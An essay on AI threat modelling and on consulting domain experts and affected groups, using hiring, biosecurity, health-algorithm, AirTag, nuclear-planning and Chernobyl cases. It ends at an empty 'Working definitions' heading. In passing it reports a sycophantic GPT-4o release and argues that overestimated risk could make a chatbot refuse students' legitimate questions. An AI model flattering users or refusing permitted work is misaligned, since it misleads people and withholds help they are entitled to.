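# Consulting experts and affected groups when modelling threats from AI

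## What an AI threat model is and where outsiders come in

An AI threat model is a structured account of how an AI system could lead to harm. It describes where the danger comes from, the steps by which it reaches people, who those people are and how badly it could hurt them. AI companies use threat models to decide what to test a new system for, which safeguards to build and sometimes whether to release it. The company's own engineers and safety researchers usually write the model, but they seldom know every field in which a general-purpose system could do damage and are rarely among the people it would harm. Outsiders, meaning anyone not on the team that writes the model, can supply some of the knowledge and experience the team lacks.

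### From software security to AI

Threat modelling began in computer security, and Microsoft employees did much of the early work from about 1999. Many practitioners now organise it around four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains their history and wording. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and often answers with a sketch of how data moves through the software. It then asks "What can go wrong?", and after that what it will do about those problems. For example, a team that notices its sign-up page is storing photographs of identity documents that nobody looks at again may stop collecting them. Finally, the team asks whether it did a good job.

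Early versions of the questions said "you", as a visiting consultant would. Shostack changed the word to "we" so that the people doing the work would take part. Shostack also points out that people always model threats from some perspective and do it better when they state which one. A team that builds a phone app will look for threats to the app and may well miss threats to the servers that another team runs.

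So a lot depends on who belongs to the "we". The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by 15 practitioners, says who should model threats: "You. Everyone." Traditional practice is narrower. As *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (Usman, Zou and Zappala, 2025) describes it, security engineers count as the experts, and they work from standard catalogues of threats. Human-centred threat modelling, a newer strand of research, looks at threats to people such as journalists, activists or refugees, and treats those people as the experts on their own risks.

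AI makes the question more pressing because an AI system can hurt people who have never used it. In software security, modellers usually want to protect the system from an attacker. An AI system can itself cause the harm, or someone can use it to harm others deliberately.

European regulators call this activity "risk modelling". They use the term in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which AI companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might come about. It says that people often use the term interchangeably with "threat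 modelling", but it avoids the latter because that term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

AI threat modelling also has roots in safety engineering, as the word "risk" suggests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces these roots to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which US analysts broke a nuclear accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results. The method suits reactors, because engineers can mostly list in advance how one might fail, but it suits general-purpose AI systems much less well. The Code calls for companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

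### Two examples: a chatbot and a hiring tool

The first example is a chatbot that might help someone misuse biology. Students and laboratory scientists use it to understand papers and plan their work, and the same abilities could help a person who wants to spread a disease. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, warns that such systems may lower the barriers to creating known or even novel biological threats. The modellers want to know the uplift, which is how much better that person does with the chatbot than in the baseline, where they have textbooks and search engines but no chatbot. Uplift can change when developers connect a model to other software. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) and specialised biological tools may together have capabilities that testers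 would not see in either alone. An attack of this kind would be rare, but it could kill a great many people who had never heard of the chatbot.

The other example is a system that screens job applicants. An employer receives two thousand applications. Software trained on the firm's past hiring decisions ranks them, and recruiters read only the top hundred. If the firm used to pass over women who had taken time out to raise children, the software may learn to do the same, even if nobody intends any harm. Each woman passed over this way loses one chance at one job, but the losses add up if many employers buy the same product, and the applicants may never find out why they were rejected. The baseline is a human recruiter, who may also discriminate.

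Threat modellers have given these two dangers very unequal attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tabulates the frontier safety frameworks of 12 developers, which are published documents on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Eleven of the 12 cover biological misuse in some form, and two, from NVIDIA and Cohere, cover unlawful discrimination. Jackson and colleagues also put algorithmic bias outside the scope of their paper. Some of this imbalance is reasonable, since the frameworks are meant for catastrophes and laws already deal with discrimination in hiring. But an employer can also ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, and a threat model that covers only catastrophes would miss that use.

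### The steps, and what an outsider could change at each

Standards bodies and regulators divide threat modelling slightly differently, but it has six basic steps. Modellers decide what counts as harm, list possible harms, write scenarios, estimate likelihood and severity, set thresholds, and decide what to do.

A company can get through the first of these without noticing that it has made a choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that planning determines which impacts the company emphasises, which stakeholders it engages and how much risk it will accept. International standards differ even on what risk is. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats it as the probability and severity of harm to people. An employer who works from ISO 31000 might record a discriminatory hiring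 tool as a legal risk to the firm. An employer who works from Guide 51 has to start with the applicants and then decide whether losing an interview counts as harm. A discrimination lawyer could tell the modellers that a hiring rule may be unlawful even if nobody meant it to exclude anyone. Applicants might raise a concern the law ignores, such as never having a human read what they wrote.

The next step is to list the possible harms. A harm missing from the list gets no scenario, estimate or threshold, and the rest of the process will probably not reveal the gap. The Code, for instance, requires every signatory to assess the risk of biological attacks, but includes non-discrimination only among the examples to draw on. Sessions in which outsiders help to think up risks often start with no list or a limited one. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026),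 a paper from Nokia Bell Labs, gives this as one reason indirect harms are hard to identify. A careers adviser might point out, for example, that some clients stop applying for jobs after enough automated rejections. The list also affects later testing. Red teams, who attack a system on purpose to find its faults, use threat models to choose which harms to look for and which groups of users to consider, as *Organization Matters* (2025) describes.

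A scenario follows one path from a source of danger to a harm. In the biological case, a person with bad intentions and little training asks the chatbot for help, gets past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them, and goes on to cause an outbreak. Each step is a claim about how the world works, and the modellers may be guessing. A virologist might tell them that the obstacle is trivial and that beginners fail at a different task, one that depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In the hiring scenario, the modellers might assume that a person checks every rejection, and a recruiter could tell them that this safeguard does not exist because nobody opens a file ranked below the hundredth.

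The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends stating key assumptions, which helps outsiders because they can only dispute assumptions they can see. Some companies also bring in outsiders to write scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that holds workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios, with external specialists "where relevant", which the developer presumably decides.

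Next the modellers estimate how likely each scenario is and how bad its result would be. The European Commission's chapter allows anything from a label such as "moderate" to a range of percentages for likelihood and a range of euros for harm, and some researchers build quantitative models of whole scenarios. A virologist can help with likelihood by judging how often a beginner would fail at a given task. Specialists are less obviously the right people to judge severity. People who have received automated rejections for a year know how that affected them, and modellers who don't consult them may class the harm as "minor" on a severity scale (a table that sorts harms into levels, such as minor, severe and catastrophic). The chapter lists lay interviews, surveys and community consultations alongside expert interviews and panels, but only as examples of methods, so a company may consult the experts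 and leave out everyone else.

A threshold is a level of capability, risk or harm that triggers a decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), it can refer to what a model can do, a quantified level of risk, the computing power used in training or an outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a typical biological example in which a developer must add security measures, controls on use and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons. In 2025, several developers announced that their models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed, and they strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Applying the biological threshold depends on what "meaningfully" and "novices" mean, and biologists are better placed than programmers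 to say whether a second-year student is a novice. For the hiring tool, a threshold might be a gap between the rates at which men and women pass the screening. An engineer can measure the gap, but how large a gap is tolerable is a legal and moral question on which the people disadvantaged by it will have views.

The last step is deciding whether to release the system, change it or hold it back. Under the European Commission's chapter, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must also describe whether input from external actors, including governments, influences that decision, and if so, by what process. This requirement would allow a company to answer that no such input does, apart from independent testing. An outsider who improved the company's understanding by correcting a scenario may therefore still have no influence on its decision.

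### Experts, affected groups and other stakeholders

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the assessment, including the developer and the regulator as well as the outsiders discussed so far. The word is so broad that a company can truthfully say it consulted stakeholders when it spoke only to other companies. Two narrower terms are more useful.

A domain expert has specialist knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur, such as virology or discrimination law. Companies can check for this expertise. For teams that test models, the drafters of the Code suggest looking for a PhD, recognised publications or three years of relevant work. An affected group consists of people who may bear the harm, whether or not they use the system. For example, an employer uses a hiring tool, but the tool may harm job applicants. Affected people's knowledge comes from their own situation, and no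 formal qualification certifies it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) notes that people may need no technical or legal knowledge to realise that something is harming them, but that safety analysis is still largely done by insider experts.

The same person can be both an expert and a member of an affected group, such as a disabled employment lawyer who is looking for a job. Affected groups are much harder to identify in some cases than in others. Almost anyone could die in an epidemic, so there is no obvious set of people to invite. Rejected job applicants are a group, but they don't know one another, and many don't know that software rejected them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* suggests engaging organisations that already act on such people's behalf, such as civil society groups and ombudsmen (public officials who handle complaints).

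### Informing, consulting and sharing the decision

Outsiders can also have more or less power. The usual reference for this is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which arranges the ways officials dealt with poor residents in American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes as eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, which Arnstein did not count as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism when officials offer nothing more. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

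Most participation relevant to threat models falls between informing people and partnering with them. An employer informs applicants by telling them that software will rank them. It consults them by surveying them about their worries, but it remains free to ignore the answers. Applicants share the decision, as partners, only when their representatives can negotiate over the threshold or block the tool.

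Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification, that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that real life might have 150 rungs. In *Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation*, the participation company Delib objects to the ranking itself, because informing or consulting people is sometimes the right thing to do. Delib has a business interest in saying so, but the biological example partly supports its argument. Wide participation in the details of an attack scenario would spread the information that the safeguards are meant to contain. That reason doesn't apply to the question of how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable, which the public can discuss without technical detail.

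### Two reasons to consult

One reason to consult outsiders is that they may know something the modellers don't. Arnstein describes a case in Denver where professional planners saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare or salary cheque. The planners and residents dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead.

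The other reason is that people may have a right to a say in what could harm them, even if they tell the modellers nothing new. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) finds that organisations publishing guidance for AI developers recommend participation both because it gives affected communities a voice in systems that shape their lives and because it helps developers anticipate risks.

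The two reasons are easy to confuse because they often justify the same meeting, but they set different standards for it. If the aim is knowledge, the modellers can stop once new interviews add nothing, and they can use any substitute that works equally well. The Nokia Bell Labs researchers offer a partial substitute, a tool in which AI agents play the stakeholders and brainstorm risks. They present it as a complement to talking with real communities. Such a tool might well find a harm that everybody had overlooked, but it cannot exercise anyone's right to a say. Similarly, a virologist may know far better than a bus driver how likely an epidemic is, but has no greater right to decide how much of that risk the two of them should run.

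## How omitted factors distorted past assessments

Assessors can correctly measure every factor on their list and still get the wrong answer because the list is incomplete. These omissions fall roughly into four kinds. Assessors may rely on a measurable quantity that is a misleading proxy for the one that matters, overlook a type of attacker, leave out one of the ways a danger causes harm, or lack knowledge of the place where the danger will occur. There are well-documented cases of each, mostly from outside AI, and in all of them somebody already knew at least part of what the assessors missed.

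### A misleading proxy: spending in place of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to decide who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, this product alone covers 70 million patients a year in the US. The slides also cite market estimates of 150 to 200 million for all software of this kind.

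The software gave each patient a risk score, which health systems treated as a sign of how much help the patient needed. The score actually predicted how much the patient's care would cost. Cost was a natural choice because ill people usually cost more to treat and insurers record every bill. The software predicted cost accurately, but the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because the two groups have unequal access to care. Suppose two people have the same heart condition, and one sees a specialist every month while the other can't get an appointment. The second person has smaller bills, so the software gives them a lower score.

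The researchers found the bias by comparing the software's scores with patients' health. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Checking the cost predictions against later bills would not have revealed this, nor would looking for race among the inputs, because the software did not use race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that 17.7% of patients receiving extra help were Black, and estimates that correcting the disparity would raise the share to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which removed most of the bias in their tests.

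Consulting doctors and patients could probably have alerted the developers to the problem. Many already knew that Black Americans have worse access to care. If the developers had explained that the score predicted spending, and asked whether spending was a fair measure of need, somebody would quite likely have objected. Asking whether the software seemed fair would have been less useful, because few patients knew it existed. Consultation could not have shown how large the error was, because only people with access to both the scores and the medical records could measure it.

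The hiring tool relies on a similar proxy. Its developers want to predict who would do the job well, but they train it on the firm's past hiring decisions.

### A missing attacker: the abusive partner

Security engineers often picture an attacker as a stranger who wants money. In a study of abusive partners, Bellini notes that tools against phishing and fraud mostly assume financial motives. An abusive partner wants control, and may share a bed, a bank account and a phone contract with the victim.

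Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, studied how abusers use technology. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's devices. Twenty-seven said abusers controlled victims' accounts, often through a family phone plan that showed them whom the victim had called. Other abusers guessed passwords or forced victims to reveal them.

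Few of these attacks took any technical skill. The abuser logs in and uses the ordinary menus, so the researchers call this person a "UI-bound adversary" (UI is short for user interface). A password does not stop someone who knows it, and a victim cannot easily lock out the phone's legal owner. All the survivors in the study were women and most had left the relationship, so the study cannot show how common each attack is. But advocates for survivors had recognised the general problem long before, and researchers had written about it for technology companies. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) offered a framework to help technology creators consider survivors' circumstances.

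In April 2021 Apple launched the AirTag, a small tag that people attach to keys or bags. Nearby Apple devices relay its location to its owner. Apple had considered the risk of stalking, so an iPhone would warn its user if a stranger's AirTag was travelling with them. For people with other phones, BGR reported that an AirTag would make a sound when it moved after three days away from its owner.

These safeguards work better against a stranger who drops a tag into somebody's bag and leaves than against an abuser who lives with an Android user. Each evening the hidden tag comes back within range of the abuser's iPhone, and the three-day countdown starts again. Fast Company (2021) described this gap within weeks of the launch. According to 9to5Mac, the National Network to End Domestic Violence, a US charity, had advised Apple in the past, "but not on AirTags". iDrop News' *Domestic Violence Advocates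 Fear AirTags Don’t Offer Enough Protection* reports that shelters were already searching the bags of new arrivals, and had found trackers in them and even in a child's stuffed animal. The charity could have told Apple about such cases. Fortune (2022) quotes Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who doubted that Apple would have made the same choices if it had consulted "even a single expert in intimate partner abuse".

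Apple changed the design in stages. In June 2021 it cut the three-day delay to between eight and 24 hours, according to The Independent. In *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022), Apple said that misuse was rare, but that talks with safety groups and police had helped it identify more improvements. It planned changes such as earlier alerts and a louder sound. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple and Google had made a joint proposal to deal with unwanted tracking across the industry. Both companies' phones supported the alerts from May 2024, three years after the launch.

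The *Class Action Complaint* (2022) against Apple cites at least two reported murders in which the killer had used an AirTag to track the victim. A judge later refused to let the claimants sue as a group, and more than 30 people then filed their own suits. According to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026), those suits quote internal documents in which Apple acknowledged that it "should have consulted domestic abuse organizations" about its policy on unwanted tracking before shipping the product. The suits also allege that Apple received more than 40,000 reports of stalking in three years, but CBS News had not been able to verify that figure when it published *Michigan lawsuit alleges Apple has failed to "adequately protect" people*.

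Apple's AirTag is the clearest of the four cases for consultation. Apple already knew some of the people who could have advised it, and it later adopted much of what critics had asked for. Consultation would not have prevented all the stalking, since people can remove a tag's speaker or buy a silent one online.

### A missing effect: fire in nuclear war planning

For decades after 1945, US planners based the number of nuclear weapons they needed on how much each would destroy. They counted damage from blast but not from fire, although large nuclear explosions can start fires that merge and burn down whole districts. Eden (2004), in *City on Fire*, argues that this omission allowed planners to demand a far larger arsenal than necessary. Planners who underestimate the area each weapon would destroy will ask for more weapons to cover the same targets, and will also underestimate how many people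 a strike would kill. Eden's analysis suggests that the true destruction could be two to five times what the planners' models predicted.

The planners knew that nuclear weapons start fires, but they believed that fire depended on too many things, such as wind and the time of year, for anyone to predict it. Before a 1953 explosion in Nevada, engineers made a test house highly fire-resistant to measure how blast affected it, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents. The test improved their knowledge of blast but taught them little about fire, which gave later planners one more reason to rely on blast.

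Surveyors at Hiroshima and Nagasaki documented the fire damage in detail, as a specialist in nuclear blast wrote in Physics Today. By the 1980s, a team under the physicist Harold Brode had developed a method for predicting fire damage that planners could add to their existing calculations. Planners nearly adopted such predictions in the early 1990s, according to the synopsis of Eden's book *Whole World on Fire*.

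Asking experts would not have been enough to solve this problem. The planners had plenty of outside experts who, according to the synopsis, reinforced the disparity between what the military knew about blast and what it knew about fire. Engineers who studied fire had less standing than those who studied blast, so a planner who wanted a second opinion would probably have gone to another blast specialist. Brode's team had worked on government contracts, so by the end the planners had access to knowledge about fire but did not use it.

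Eden attributes the omission to organisations' tendency to concentrate on what they do well and gradually lose sight of the rest. In his 2005 review of *Whole World on Fire*, Peter Zimmerman reads the book as alleging a conspiracy and rejects that claim. He sees badly paid people who worked in secrecy and under pressure, plus the usual inertia of government. The two accounts are closer than the review suggests, since neither depends on anyone having hidden anything.

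### Missing local knowledge: the Cumbrian sheep farmers

After the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium out of the air and onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the British government banned farmers in the affected areas from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and said the ban would last about three weeks. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the episode in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992).

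The scientists had measured the caesium and predicted how fast it would disappear from the grass. They relied on experience with clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soils, where the caesium stayed within reach of the roots and kept returning to the grass and the sheep that ate it.

The scientists also knew little about hill farming. Officials suggested keeping sheep longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Farmers replied that there wasn't enough of it, and they would need what there was for the winter. To test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, would reduce contamination, scientists spread it on the hills and fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hill would lose condition inside a fence, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much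 the same reason.

Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium had been there before Chernobyl, because the nearby Sellafield nuclear site had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists at first told them that measurements could distinguish the two sources and showed that the caesium came from Chernobyl. The scientists later accepted that about half of it came from elsewhere, including the 1957 fire and old weapons tests.

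The farmers could not have corrected the whole assessment, because they had no way to measure caesium and no reason to know its chemistry. But they could have said what their land was like, and a specialist in upland soils could have explained why that mattered. The farmers were the better experts on feeding and fencing. They did speak up about both, so the failure there was that officials didn't treat what they heard as evidence.

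### Omissions that exaggerate a danger

Most of these omissions hid a harm, but an omission can also make a threat look larger than it is. The nuclear planners underestimated what each weapon would do and overestimated how many they needed. Zimmerman accuses Eden of a similar mistake in the other direction. One map of Hiroshima in Eden's book leaves out the area that blast destroyed, so fire seems to account for all the damage. The book's opening example also has a bomb explode at ground level, which weakens the blast, although planners would normally choose an airburst. The blast specialist who replied in Physics Today nevertheless thought the records of fire damage agreed with modern predictions.

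Omitted factors can also distort assessments of whether a chatbot could help someone misuse biology. Modellers who overlook tacit knowledge, which even state weapons programmes have struggled to pass on, may assume that a beginner with good instructions will succeed. They would then overestimate how much the chatbot helps, and the company behind it might refuse students' legitimate questions for little gain in safety.

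Modellers can also overlook the problems that safeguards cause. Apple found that people were receiving stalking alerts because they had borrowed someone's keys or travelled in a car where a relative had left earphones. Earlier alerts would presumably cause more of these false alarms, and people may start to ignore the alerts. Survivors of abuse are the right people to ask about the danger of a slow alert, but Apple also needed to hear from families who share keys and cars to learn about false alarms.

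### The hindsight objection

Assessors hear many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and they can't tell at the time which ones will matter. The person who was right is easy to find only in hindsight. The four cases are also well known because something went wrong in them. Long consultations that find nothing are rarely written about, so these cases can't show how often consultation is worth the effort.

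That limits what anyone can conclude from them, but it is still fair to ask whether the knowledge existed, in a form the assessors could have used, before they made their decision. For AirTag, it did. Three years before the launch, Freed and colleagues had noted that abusers could buy GPS trackers cheaply, and had proposed that engineers review each new feature from an abuser's point of view. Outside critics also saw the problem quickly. Within a month of the launch, WIRED published an opinion piece, *Apple's AirTags Are a Gift to Stalkers*, whose argument was based on things abusers were already doing, such as tracking partners through family phone plans.

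The objection has more force in the case of fire. As late as 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that despite intense study there was still "no basis for estimating" the probability of mass fires. Zimmerman likewise notes that reliable methods of calculation did not appear until the 1980s. So the early planners had a decent excuse for not producing a number, though that excuse no longer held once Brode's team had a working method. But by leaving fire out, the early planners in effect put its contribution at zero, which the ruins of Hiroshima had already shown was wrong. They could have given a wide range, or told the president that their figures excluded fire. The blast specialist in Physics Today agreed with Eden that early targeting plans might have been different if researchers had put the same effort into fire as into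 blast.

The other two cases are mixed. It was common knowledge before the health-care software was written that Black patients had worse access to care, but nobody had shown how this affected the scores until the 2019 study. In Cumbria, the farmers objected to the fenced plots during the experiment, so criticism of that mistake doesn't depend on hindsight, though criticism of the mistake about soil may.

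Assessors who had consulted widely would have learned some things in time, and in other cases would have received only an unquantified warning. Even then, they might not have acted. The planners who had Brode's method did not use it, and in 2025 OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o after some of its testers had said that something felt slightly off.

### What AI developers and researchers leave out

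Stories about single failures cannot show which omissions are common in AI. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by comparing what developers and researchers worry about with the harms that journalists have reported.

To find out which risks developers report, the researchers used Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Many models there come with a model card, a short document that describes the model and is supposed to mention its risks. In July 2024 the researchers collected 461,181 cards and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had one, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for risk information unchanged. The 9,668 cards with real content mentioned risks 37,401 times, often in text copied from another card. Removing the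 repeats left 2,863 distinct risks.

They used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories, and checked samples of its work by hand. They took researchers' concerns from the 967 entries of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 43 published frameworks, and actual harms from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news reports. For the comparison, they counted every mention in the model cards, including the copied ones.

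Developers wrote mostly about two things. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of their mentions, against 27% of the recorded incidents, and technical failures and limitations made up 37%, against 24%. These are real problems that account for about half of all incidents. In the other five categories the three sources differ more:

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
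|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The largest gap in developers' model cards is malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. In one, criminals used faked videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The model cards are rarely this detailed. In one card, the developers warn that a video model "outputs realistic faces" but don't say who might use the faces or against whom. Developers also say little about privacy, which puzzles Rao and colleagues because privacy depends directly on how a model works and what data went into it.

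Researchers do better on malicious use, but they still give it a smaller share of their attention than it has of incidents, and they give misinformation less than half its share. They give slow social changes, such as rising inequality, much more attention than the news does. Rao and colleagues consider this forward-looking because such harms take years to appear and seldom make headlines.

The percentages in each column show how one group divides its attention, so developers who write a great deal about bias will have a low figure for fraud even if they mention it often. For example, 4% of 37,401 mentions is still about 1,500. GPT-4o also made mistakes. When the researchers tested it on the MIT repository, its labels matched the human coders' 83% of the time, and many of the disagreements involved malicious use or misinformation, two of the categories that matter most here.

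News reports are an incomplete record of harm. A woman who never learns that software rejected her job application cannot tell a journalist about it, and a biological attack that has not happened yet will not appear in a database of past incidents, however likely it is. A developer who used past incidents as a checklist could miss both the harm a hiring tool does to applicants and the risk that a chatbot helps someone carry out such an attack.

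Consultation could help most with malicious use, because testing a model cannot show developers what people will choose to do with it. Bank investigators know how fraudsters work, and organisations that support victims of abuse could have predicted that people would use the chatbot Grok to make intimate images of others without their consent. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that affected communities, civil society groups, lawyers and specialists in fields such as health care and finance are missing from all three of their sources.

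Many developers have not got as far as choosing whom to consult about risks. The share of model cards with any section on risks fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, possibly because so many new models are adaptations of older ones. Some developers who left the model card template blank surely knew of risks they could have listed without consulting anyone.

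## Deciding what counts as harm, and to whom

The way modellers define harm can exclude some harms from a threat model before anyone starts listing them. Harm here means a loss to someone or something that the assessment treats as mattering. Modellers have to choose whose losses count, which kinds of loss count, what to compare a person's situation with, and how to rank one loss against another. Any of these choices can determine whether a chatbot or a hiring tool appears to do harm.

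### Worse off than when?

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treated harm as a setback to a person's interests, the separate components of their well-being. He was interested in harms that concern the law, so he also required that whoever caused the setback was at fault and had violated the victim's rights. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, drops those requirements because people can hurt someone without being to blame. Threat modellers should probably drop them too, since a hiring tool can shut people out of work even if its developers took every reasonable care.

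The word "setback" implies a comparison. Perry prefers to compare the victim's situation with how it was before. Feinberg compared it with how it would otherwise have been, as do many later philosophers. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) sets out a version in which an event is harmful overall if the person would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account.

The two comparisons usually agree, but Perry discusses a real case from Wisconsin in which they don't. Two fires with separate causes joined and burned down a house. The owner was worse off than before, so on the before-and-after test both fires did harm. But either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so on the counterfactual test neither did. Immerman says in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that cases where a second cause would have done the same harm anyway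 have led some philosophers to suggest giving up the counterfactual account, or even the notion of harm.

In Feinberg's own example, however, a kidnapper detains a contestant on the day of the Miss America pageant, which she would have won, along with a million dollars. Feinberg held that she is no worse off than she was the day before, so she has not been harmed under the before-and-after test. She has been harmed under the counterfactual test, because she would otherwise have a million dollars more.

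A before-and-after test of harm, which asks whether an event left someone worse off than before, would miss most discrimination in hiring, because a rejected applicant had no job before she applied and has none afterwards. A strict counterfactual test, which asks whether someone is worse off than they would otherwise have been, can fail in cases of biological misuse. A person who gets dangerous help from one chatbot might have got it from another, so each company can say with some truth that its own product made no difference. The test could therefore excuse every one of several companies that made the same disaster possible.

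Feinberg also imagined that a second gang would have kidnapped the contestant if the first had not. In that case she was not harmed under either test, yet he thought the kidnappers had obviously harmed her. A woman is in much the same position if biased software rejects her and a biased recruiter would have rejected her too.

Some philosophers define harm without comparing outcomes. *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner, 2014) describes a non-comparative account, on which an event harms people if it causes them to be in a bad state, whatever the alternative was. Seana Shiffrin defends a version in which, according to *Harm* (Rabenberg), the bad state is one that clashes severely with the person's will. On either view, a year of unwanted unemployment would count as a harm regardless of what a different recruiter would have done. But modellers also need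 to know how much harm an AI system adds, which requires comparing its effects with a baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

Under the counterfactual comparison, whether an event counts as harm depends on which baseline the modellers choose. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) make this choice part of their definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They give each outcome a number for how good it is for the person, and an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default. The default need not be what would have happened otherwise. If the default for the rejected applicant is a fair reading of her application, the biased software harms her even though the recruiter would have been no better. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) also proposes a formal definition, which measures harm against a default action that somebody has to choose.

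Beckers and colleagues expect people to disagree about the default, and they consider it a strength of their definition that it shows what the dispute is about. In one of their examples, software is generally more accurate than doctors at finding brain tumours, but it misses one that a doctor would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may both have the facts right and still disagree. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had made the diagnosis. The hospital says that using the software is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other results the policy could have produced.

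In the hiring case, suppose 1,000 women apply to a firm. A human recruiter would have interviewed 30 of them, and a fair process would have interviewed 60. The software picks 40, including 20 of the recruiter's 30. Women as a group get ten more interviews than the recruiter would have given them, so the firm could truthfully report an improvement, although ten women the recruiter would have picked get no interview. The group also gets 20 fewer interviews than under a fair process, so a discrimination lawyer could truthfully report a shortfall.

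The chatbot's baseline is usually an internet search. Suppose that, out of a hundred beginners, five can do a harmless practice task with a search engine, 15 with one company's chatbot and 14 with a rival's. The first company's chatbot helps ten more people succeed than the search engine does, but only one more than the rival's chatbot does. If each company used the other's existing chatbot as its baseline, both could conclude that their products add next to nothing, although chatbots have tripled the number of people who succeed. Search is also becoming harder to use as a baseline because search engines now show AI-written answers.

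California has settled part of this question in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The law excludes some risks from its definition of "catastrophic risk", according to the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). One exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained model that underlies a chatbot. A company can therefore cite a textbook or a website to claim this exclusion, but not a rival's chatbot.

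Experts can also be unsure which baseline to use when rating harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts judged 24 risks. One expert asked whether the study meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI. The expert's example was a formula that doctors use to estimate how well the kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some die waiting. The most plausible alternative is an expensive blood test, which those patients' insurance might not cover. The expert asked whether that should make the formula's harm larger or smaller.

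When current practice is the baseline, the worse a society already treats a group, the less additional harm a new system can appear to do to it. That is a serious objection to using current practice as the only baseline for discrimination. The objection matters less for biological misuse, where modellers want to know how much danger a chatbot adds and nobody is entitled to a search engine that is easier or harder to use. Experts can estimate what would have happened without a system, but they have no special authority on what applicants or patients were entitled to expect. Affected groups should therefore have a say in choosing baselines that depend on those entitlements.

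### Working definitions

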